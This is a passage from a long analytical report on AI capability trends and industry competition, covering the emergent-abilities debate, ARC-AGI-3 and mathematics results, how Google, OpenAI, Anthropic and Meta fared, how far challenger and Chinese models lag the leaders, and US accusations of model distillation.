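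A steeper overall trend makes these transitions faster. If a benchmark's scores follow an S-curve with the slope Epoch estimated for ARC-AGI, they rise from 10% to 90% over about 21 ECI points. That takes three and a half years at 6 points a year, and eighteen months at 14 points a year. Some benchmarks that now seem to be solved suddenly may be going through the same stages more quickly.

### The "emergent abilities" debate

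Researchers argued about a similar question before reasoning models existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. GPT-3's smaller versions, for example, could do almost no multi-digit arithmetic, but performance rose sharply once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models. If they were right, a developer might discover a new, possibly dangerous ability only after training the model.

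Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Most of the tasks gave no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose an answer has 20 parts, the model gets each part right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The chance of a point is then p^20:

| Accuracy on each part | Chance that all 20 are right |
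|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, the score can stay near zero and then shoot up even if accuracy on each part of the answer improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many symbols were wrong, and the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. They also tested the models on more questions and found that the smaller ones had been slightly better than chance all along. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

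The reply explains much of the original evidence, and forecasters can use a measure that gives partial credit to anticipate a jump in one that doesn't. But the jump can still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum gets little value from an answer with 19 of its 20 digits right. Forecasters also have to know in advance which smooth measure to watch and what level of it will be enough, and for a new ability they often don't.

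### ARC-AGI-3

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of how efficiently AI agents learn to operate unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. Claude Opus 5 took a clear lead in July, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November.

That perfect score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, so the fairest comparison is a rise from under 1% to 79% in about eight months. The gap of about 30 points between Astra's two scores shows how much can depend on the software around a model, which a developer can change without a new training run.

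The ECI record rose by roughly 15 points over the same eight months. On a benchmark with the slope of the original ARC-AGI, going from 1% to 79% would take almost twice as many points. So either ARC-AGI-3 has an unusually sharp threshold or models improved at this kind of task faster than at most others. Developers had good reason to work on this kind of task, since the test was new and widely followed, and every model failed it. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

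### Open problems in mathematics

The sharpest change of 2026 came in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by an analyst who writes as djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was resolved in November.

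By AI Impacts' formula, this is a discontinuity. If mathematicians took 34 years to resolve fewer than 32 of these problems, then resolving 32 in six months put the count more than 33 years ahead of its earlier trend. The ECI shows nothing like that. Even on mathematics benchmarks alone, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 170, which was a record but only four points above its overall score at the time. (People also chose to count solved problems after the wave had begun, much as AI Impacts' contributors suggested technologies already known for abrupt progress.)

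A threshold would explain the difference. Famous open problems are ones that the best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so AI systems somewhat weaker than those mathematicians solve almost none of them. Once the systems become slightly stronger, they can solve many of them, and developers can set many agents to work on these problems at once. Proofs also suit AI particularly well because software can check many of them, so a system can fail hundreds of times and still identify the attempt that works. If this explanation is right, the number of solved problems should grow more slowly once AI has solved the easier ones, unless the systems keep improving fast enough to solve the harder ones.

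The threshold also did not leave one company far ahead of the rest. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day, November 23, 2026. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

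## Who made AI's earlier breakthroughs, and who profited from them?

The people who had the ideas behind modern AI seldom made the most money from them. The economist David Teece described the general pattern in his 1986 article "Profiting from Technological Innovation". He argued that who profits from an invention depends mainly on how easily rivals can copy it and on who controls its complementary assets. These are the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as factories, a sales force or a repair service. When copying is easy, profits tend to go to whoever already has those assets.

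One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner. EMI, a British company better known for its records, launched the first one in the early 1970s, and the scanner's inventor later shared a Nobel Prize. But the machine was complicated, so hospitals needed training and servicing, and EMI had little experience of providing either. General Electric already sold X-ray equipment to hospitals and soon had a scanner of its own. EMI left the business within about eight years.

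An inventor without such assets can try to rent them. This works well for generic assets that many suppliers offer, such as warehouse space, but badly for a specialised asset with only one or two owners, who can demand most of the profit. The most important assets in AI are computing power and access to customers. AI inventions are fairly easy to copy because researchers publish papers and change jobs, although the leading developers have published much less about their best models since 2023.

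### AlexNet and the auction

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was a much larger version of an older design, the convolutional neural network. Such networks scan an image for small patterns such as edges and combine them into larger ones. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained them to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters. Training it on 1.3 million photographs took about six days on two Nvidia graphics cards designed for video games.

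Contestants could make five guesses about each image, and an error meant that all five were wrong. AlexNet beat the runner-up by almost 11 points. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 15.3%. At the earlier pace, that improvement of 10.5 points would have taken more than four years, so AlexNet was a little over three years early. (Two contests are not much of a trend.)

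Earlier winners had relied on designing visual features by hand, a skill that soon lost most of its value in the contest. But these groups had few sales to protect, and they could learn how the new method worked from the paper. By 2014 almost every serious entrant used convolutional networks.

Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever set up a company called DNNresearch, which had three employees and no product, and auctioned it. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which draws on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, names the bidders as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then an independent start-up. Technology Times reports that DeepMind dropped out early and Microsoft at about $22 million, while Baidu and Google kept bidding past $40 million. Google bought the company in March 2013 for $44 million.

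Google could also offer computing on a scale that a university could not. According to MIT Technology Review, it asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". In 2014 a Google team won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 6.7%. Nvidia, which had no part in the idea, probably gained more than anyone. AI developers bought so many of its chips that in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

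AlexNet was better from the start on the measure the field already used, so Hinton's research was not disruptive in Christensen's sense, although the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) presented it as an example of "disruptive innovation".

### From the transformer to ChatGPT

In June 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer in the paper "Attention Is All You Need". The researchers designed it for translation, and Google mostly used it to improve products it already had. In October 2019, for example, Google said a transformer called BERT would help its search engine interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

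OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit with Sutskever among its founders, trained transformers to predict text and made each one much larger than the last. The first GPT had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI couldn't pay for this alone. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors.

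In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free website as a research preview. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within two months.

Google could have built something similar. It had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not released it to the general public. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it had trained on 780 billion tokens. Training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token, which is eight times as many as GPT-3 took.

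All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, and most of them founded start-ups. Noam Shazeer, who had also worked on LaMDA, left in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion, about sixty times what it had paid for DNNresearch, in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back to work on Gemini.

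### Why Google waited

People have blamed Google's delay on fear for its search revenue, caution about errors and the way it organised research. The first-hand accounts mostly mention caution. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin discussed the delay in a talk at Stanford in December 2025 (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after the transformer paper and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things.

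Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave employees a similar reason two weeks after ChatGPT's release. He said that people expect to be able to trust Google's answers, so the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up. Shazeer has also said that large companies consider launching anything fun too risky for their brands.

Chatbot mistakes were a bigger risk for Google than for OpenAI. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard, Google's hurried response to ChatGPT, included a wrong answer about a space telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then lost about $100 billion in market value in one day. ChatGPT often made mistakes too, but they did OpenAI little harm.

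Google's organisation explains the underinvestment that Brin described better than fear of embarrassment, which wouldn't have stopped Google from training larger models without releasing them. Google had two separate AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind (bought in 2014). David Luan, who worked on large models at both OpenAI and Google, recalled in a 2024 podcast interview that Google Brain gave researchers credits to use for computing time, so anyone who wanted to do a giant training run had to persuade about twenty colleagues to give up their own work. OpenAI, by contrast, put most of its computing power into a few large models.

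Fear for search revenue is harder to document, partly because executives have little reason to admit it. But they did have a motive, since search advertising brought in $162 billion of Alphabet's $283 billion revenue in 2022, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on ads. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

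The timing fits Arrow's replacement effect. Google saw little to gain from a chatbot while nobody else had a popular one, then opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Caution about errors would also explain this, because a rival's success made waiting riskier, so the timing doesn't favor either explanation. The direct evidence best supports caution and scattered effort, though concern about search revenue probably made Google more willing to accept both. Any harm to that revenue was slow to appear, as it had grown to $198 billion by 2024.

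### How Google caught up

Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The merged group used both teams' researchers and computing power to develop one family of models, Gemini, which Google launched that December. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had briefly taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI was now the company worried about falling behind. Fortune's *Sergey Brin* page lists a December 2025 article on OpenAI's eight-week "code red" to fend off Google.

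The merger would have achieved much less without Google's other assets. Google had used its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015, so it depended on Nvidia less than its competitors did. Alphabet, its parent company, made a profit of $100 billion in 2024 and could raise its capital spending from $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025 without asking investors for money. Google also did not need to find new customers. By July 2025, two billion people a month were seeing the AI summaries it had added to its search results.

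Hassabis also credits the founders. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he said that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" and that the founders' involvement had helped to get the resources for training large models. Brin had retired just before the pandemic. In a May 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he described returning to the office and mentioned an encounter with someone from OpenAI. The old caution remained. According to TubeGraph's summary of the same interview, Brin recalled that engineers hesitated to put AI-written code into Gemini in case it contained mistakes. Hassabis's praise for his employer's founders is weak evidence, though, and Google would have had the chips, cash and customers without their involvement.

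Google's history fits poorly with a simple reading of Teece. In 2017 Google had both the idea and every complementary asset, so on that reading it should have profited from the start. OpenAI still built the first mass product, because Google had not put its assets to use. Those assets later helped Google survive its late entry, as Mergenthaler's typefaces had helped Mergenthaler.

### Anthropic passes OpenAI

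Former OpenAI researchers, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021 with a focus on AI safety (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). Some had worked on GPT-3 and on OpenAI's scaling laws, so the company started with much of OpenAI's knowledge, but it lacked computing power and customers. Amazon and Google invested in it, rented it data centres and sold its models to their cloud customers.

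Anthropic first slightly outperformed GPT-4 in early 2024, and in November 2026 its best model was roughly level with OpenAI's. The company's revenue stayed small for much longer. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

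| Date | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Annualised revenue | About $9 billion | Over $20 billion |
| April 2026 | Annualised revenue | $30 billion | About $24 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Revenue in the quarter | $16.95 billion | About $10 billion |

Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The April figures come from Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. For the third quarter, Anthropic's figure comes from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) and OpenAI's from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which relies on a person familiar with the matter. Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, and projected that the two might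 cross in mid-2026.

Epoch AI points out that when a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. To erase Anthropic's lead in the third quarter, this difference would have to account for about $7 billion, or 41%, of Anthropic's reported revenue. So Anthropic's lead is probably real but smaller than reported.

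Anthropic concentrated on businesses, especially those that employ programmers. AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled* attributes much of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, a programming agent it launched in May 2025. Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $2.5 billion by February 2026. AlgeriaTech also reports that businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that Anthropic's share of business spending on AI had risen from 24% to 40% in a year. If businesses still provided 80% in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue from them was about $13.6 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue from all its customers.

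Forlini reports that OpenAI responded to the threat by cutting prices until its models were among the most affordable, which attracted more software engineers, and that by August it was making more from businesses than from consumers. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's.

The recovery then stalled. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (The News International, 2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the same report, adds that revenue had barely changed since the end of September and that insiders blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter, and its advertising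 business had annualised revenue of $3 billion.

### Revenue is not yet profit

Anthropic has passed OpenAI in sales, but it spends most of its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous one. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had to buy at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

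To secure cheaper capacity, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, calculates that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion of this to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Google is therefore Anthropic's competitor, supplier and reseller, and it makes money from Anthropic's success even when Claude beats Gemini.

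By Teece's reasoning, the owners of the data centres should end up with much of the profit. Anthropic has some protection because at least three large companies compete to rent it computing power, which makes the asset more generic than it would be with one owner. It is also building its own dedicated infrastructure. Investors evidently expect it to keep a large share of the profit. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that early trading briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion. But that valuation reflects expected profit, and the shares lost more than half of their initial gain the same afternoon.

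### Meta loses its place

Meta's experience shows that computing power does not guarantee a good model. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that came close to the best private ones.

Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and disappointed many developers. Meta advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. But it had submitted a version tuned for conversation, and the version the public could download ranked far lower. Meta also postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family. By then DeepSeek had released an open-weight reasoning model, and Meta had none.

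Zuckerberg responded by buying expertise. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each to join. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents the model as the first step of a new effort to scale up. An improved version came out in July, and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes it as much better at programming and using computers.

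By August 2026, the rebuilding had returned Meta to the group just behind the leaders. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), the announcement of its October model, Meta says the model leads on personal and professional tasks for agents, but this is the company's own description.

It is still unclear to outsiders why Llama 4 fell short. But Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies greatly between models from the same company, so a developer can waste an enormous advantage in chips on one badly chosen design.

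### Which theories of failure fit?

| Explanation | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected customers | The first stage of ChatGPT's challenge to Google Search | AlexNet and Claude, which won by being better |
| New arrangements of familiar parts | Possibly Meta, which invested heavily and still fell behind | Google, which had already built large transformers and a chatbot |
| Obsolete skills | Image recognition after AlexNet | Anthropic, whose founders used the skills they had learned at OpenAI |
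| The replacement effect | Google before ChatGPT, in part | Meta, which gave Llama away and had no model sales to protect |
| Incumbents outbid entrants | Google's purchase of DNNresearch | Anthropic, which stayed independent |
| Weight of numbers | Anthropic, one of many start-ups | Google's recovery |

ChatGPT is the closest of these cases to Christensen's pattern. The first version was clearly a worse source of facts than Google, because it gave made-up answers and lacked information about recent events. People used it for things a search engine did badly, such as drafting letters and explaining computer code. ChatGPT improved, and in October 2024 OpenAI added web search, putting it in direct competition with Google. Dean's reason for holding back also resembles the disk drive makers' reasoning, because Google judged chatbots by the accuracy its existing users wanted. But the second half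 of the pattern has not happened. Google's search revenue kept growing, and Google now has its own chatbot.

Anthropic's rise doesn't look like disruption, because Claude was neither cheap nor inferior and it appealed to businesses that OpenAI also wanted. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, are more like Alan Shugart, who left IBM and later co-founded the disk drive maker Seagate. Staff who leave with an incumbent's knowledge can skip years of learning, and the incumbent can do little to stop them.

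But most start-ups of this kind did not succeed. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all had well-known founders and plenty of money. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired Adept's leaders and Google rehired Shazeer from Character.AI. Anthropic differed partly in that two large cloud companies were willing to supply it with computing power without taking control.

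## How far behind the leaders are their challengers?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 later leaders up to June 2026. None had led for 100 days, and the median model kept first place for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times and takes it as a sign of much fiercer competition.

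Competition is fierce, but only three companies have ever held the lead. Of the 17 models that have led in Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, 12 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. Eight times, OpenAI replaced its own model at the top. Some of the turnover is noise, since four of the 17 beat the previous record by less than a point. If taking the lead required a full-point improvement, GPT-4 would have kept it until April 2024.

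### How close outsiders have come

The lag is the time between a leader first reaching a score and a challenger reaching it. Leaders release models in steps, so a challenger's score usually falls between two records and the lag is a range. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 139.7 in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 about four months earlier, and o1 had scored 142.7 about one month earlier, so R1 was between one and four months behind. The same calculation works for other challengers in Epoch's table:

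| Challenger | Release | Points below the record | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 1.0 | 1–2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1–4 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.6 | About 3 |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 12.3 | 9–11 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4–5 |
| xAI's Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 6.3 | 6–8 |

Grok 4 came closest to taking the lead, with the help of a great deal of computing power. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much training compute for it as OpenAI used for GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out four weeks later and scored three points higher, and within about a year xAI had fallen at least six months behind.

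Thinking Machines released two models together, and the smaller one scored 150.2, slightly above Inkling's 148.7. That put the company about level with GPT-5, which was by then eleven months old. Anthropic once closed a gap of similar length. In July 2023 its Claude 2 was 6.7 points behind GPT-4, about a year of progress at the rate of the time, and Claude 3 Opus took the lead less than eight months later. But Anthropic needed to gain only seven points, because GPT-4's record still stood. If the top score keeps rising at today's faster rate, Thinking Machines would have to gain about 21 points to catch up as quickly.

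### Why the published figures differ

Estimates of the lag range from three months to ten, partly because they cover different periods and tests.

| Comparison with the best private or American models | Period or date | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on the ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models on the ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese models on the ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
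| Open-weight models on photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight models on cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |

The first, fourth and fifth figures appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the definition of "caught up". Epoch AI got its four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the most recent record-holder that was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress on the current trend, so six months seems the more natural reading.

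Epoch AI counts scores within one point as equal when it calculates the seven-month average lag for Chinese models. The average also includes an early period when Chinese developers were much further behind, as none matched GPT-4 until May 2024, fourteen months after its release. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese and open-weight figures mostly describe the same companies.

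A daily average is also longer than the lag on the day a challenger releases a model, because the lag grows between releases. On July 15, 2026, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was seven to eight months behind. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the lag to four or five months.

Another measure of the gap is how long a leading model's score goes unmatched. No Chinese model matched o1 for seven months, o3 for nine, GPT-5 for eight or Gemini 3 Pro for six. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-mini in four months, but that was unusually fast, so R1 alone is a poor guide to how quickly Chinese developers catch up.

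### Which tests count

Kimi K3 looks much closer to the front on some tests than on others. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put it about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 is good at. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

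If scaling01's trend lines continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

The difference between public and private benchmarks is probably the best evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them to tests more than the leaders do. A comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long an open-weight model took to pass each score after a closed model first passed it. The lag was almost twice as long on benchmarks whose questions are private. Developers can practise on public questions, or train on them by accident.

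Some of the difference may have other causes. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, so that the developer never sees the questions. A badly configured host can lower the score. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have made the leaders look further ahead. But developers of closed models have more business customers and learn from how they use the models, so the lag on real work may be longer than on any benchmark.

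Unreleased models also add to the lag, though not always by much. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, and scaling01 estimates that it would have scored about 161 on the ECI. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which also scores higher than Kimi K3, nine days later, so counting from the private model lengthens K3's lag by only nine days. The effect is larger when leaders hold back several models or keep one private for many months.

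It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. The best Chinese ECI score rose by about 12 points a year between R1 and Kimi K3, slower than the leaders' 14. But if the calculation starts with DeepSeek-V3, released 25 days before R1, the rate is about 16, faster than the leaders'. The evidence best fits a fairly steady lag of about half a year on the ECI, and a longer one on private tests.

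### The argument that small developers will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. Their "meek" developer spends the same amount on training every year, for instance $1,000. They assume that cheaper chips give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and that better methods make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective, so this developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. A frontier developer gets the same benefits and also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

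They use a scaling law of the kind described in the first section:

error = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

Here C is effective compute and 1.7 is the error that no model can avoid. If both developers start with 10^20 operations, which is what $1,000 buys in the paper, their avoidable errors change as follows:

| Years | Small developer | Frontier developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
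| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.01 | Almost 0 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. After that, the frontier developer has so little avoidable error left that extra spending hardly helps, while the small developer keeps improving. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan's team at OpenAI estimated in 2020, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that small developers benefit fully from better methods. The same researchers' study of algorithmic progress gives a reason to doubt this, since its figures imply that a developer that stayed at 10^16 operations gained only about 1.3-fold a year in efficiency. If a small developer's methods improved at that rate and the frontier developer's at 2.8-fold, the gap would peak at about 0.42, twice as high as if both benefited equally, and close much more slowly.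 Leaders can also keep their methods secret, which would stop small developers from using them.

Gundlach and colleagues are themselves unsure that the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A model that learns from its own attempts can acquire skills that human text never contained, so it doesn't face the limit that a model approaches by predicting that text. Their data were also inconclusive. Among models sold at a similar low price, the best had been closing in on the overall leader, but when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to be steady or growing.

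### Two engineers

A year later, most of the same group concluded that convergence depends on what people value. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can complete with an acceptable risk of failure.

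Suppose a task consists of separate steps and the model fails at each with probability ε. It completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. The following made-up failure rates show what happens as two models improve:

| | Leader | Challenger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now:** failures per step | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | |
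| Success on a 10-step task | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1 point |
| Longest task at 50% success | 693 steps | 346 steps | 347 steps |
| **Later:** failures per step | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 | |
| Success on a 10-step task | 99.9% | 99.75% | 0.15 points |
| Longest task at 50% success | 6,931 steps | 2,772 steps | 4,159 steps |

Although both engineers are using the same two models, the first soon has little reason to pay for the leading one, while the second has more reason than before.

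Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a measure has a ceiling, as a percentage score does, the gap eventually closes even if the leader's compute grows much faster. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. They assume that performance never falls as compute increases and that growth is reasonably regular. Neither METR's time horizon nor the ECI has a ceiling, and the ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Their result therefore implies that if leaders keep increasing their compute faster than everyone else, the gap on the ECI will grow, even as one benchmark after another saturates.

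In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion. Anyone who only wants to beat people therefore no longer needs a powerful computer, but beating the best chess program still requires one.

The rule also doesn't specify how long convergence takes, and when performance has a ceiling, the gap usually widens before it narrows. Even a tiny lead can be valuable in competition, for example when a contract goes to the best-performing model. But some tasks, including some cyberattacks, require only a fixed level of skill, and an attacker whose model is good enough may not care that a better one exists. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned fixes for Firefox security flaws into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

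### Distillation

A developer can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can train the weaker model to reproduce the stronger model's answers to many questions or tasks. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades in reinforcement learning. Either way, the developer saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Companies routinely distil their own models.

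On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. MeriTalk lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and reports the allegation that they had extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies said the companies had sent requests by several routes to get around restrictions, and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation formed "the core" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

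China rejected the accusations, and a foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In July, Beijing had made a similar charge in return, AFP reported in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

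Large-scale distillation seems likely, since Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations, but its contribution to the Chinese models is much less clear. A few billion tokens is tiny next to the 15.6 trillion that Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1-405B, so distillation on that scale could not have replaced pre-training, but it could have made a large difference in post-training, which needs far less text. When US officials accused Moonshot of copying in July, researchers replied that there was no evidence that it had used distillation to build Kimi K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Claude Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before K3, so if Moonshot did copy American models, it probably relied mostly on older ones.

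scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress. Chinese developers began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could tuning for popular benchmarks or the fact that following is easier than leading.

A company that depends on distillation also has to wait for someone else to release a stronger model, which makes it hard to take the lead. In April 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios argued that models built this way might also prove unreliable (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Kimi K3's scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that such models lack real ability, unless Moonshot distilled very little.

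### Limits on chips and on access to models

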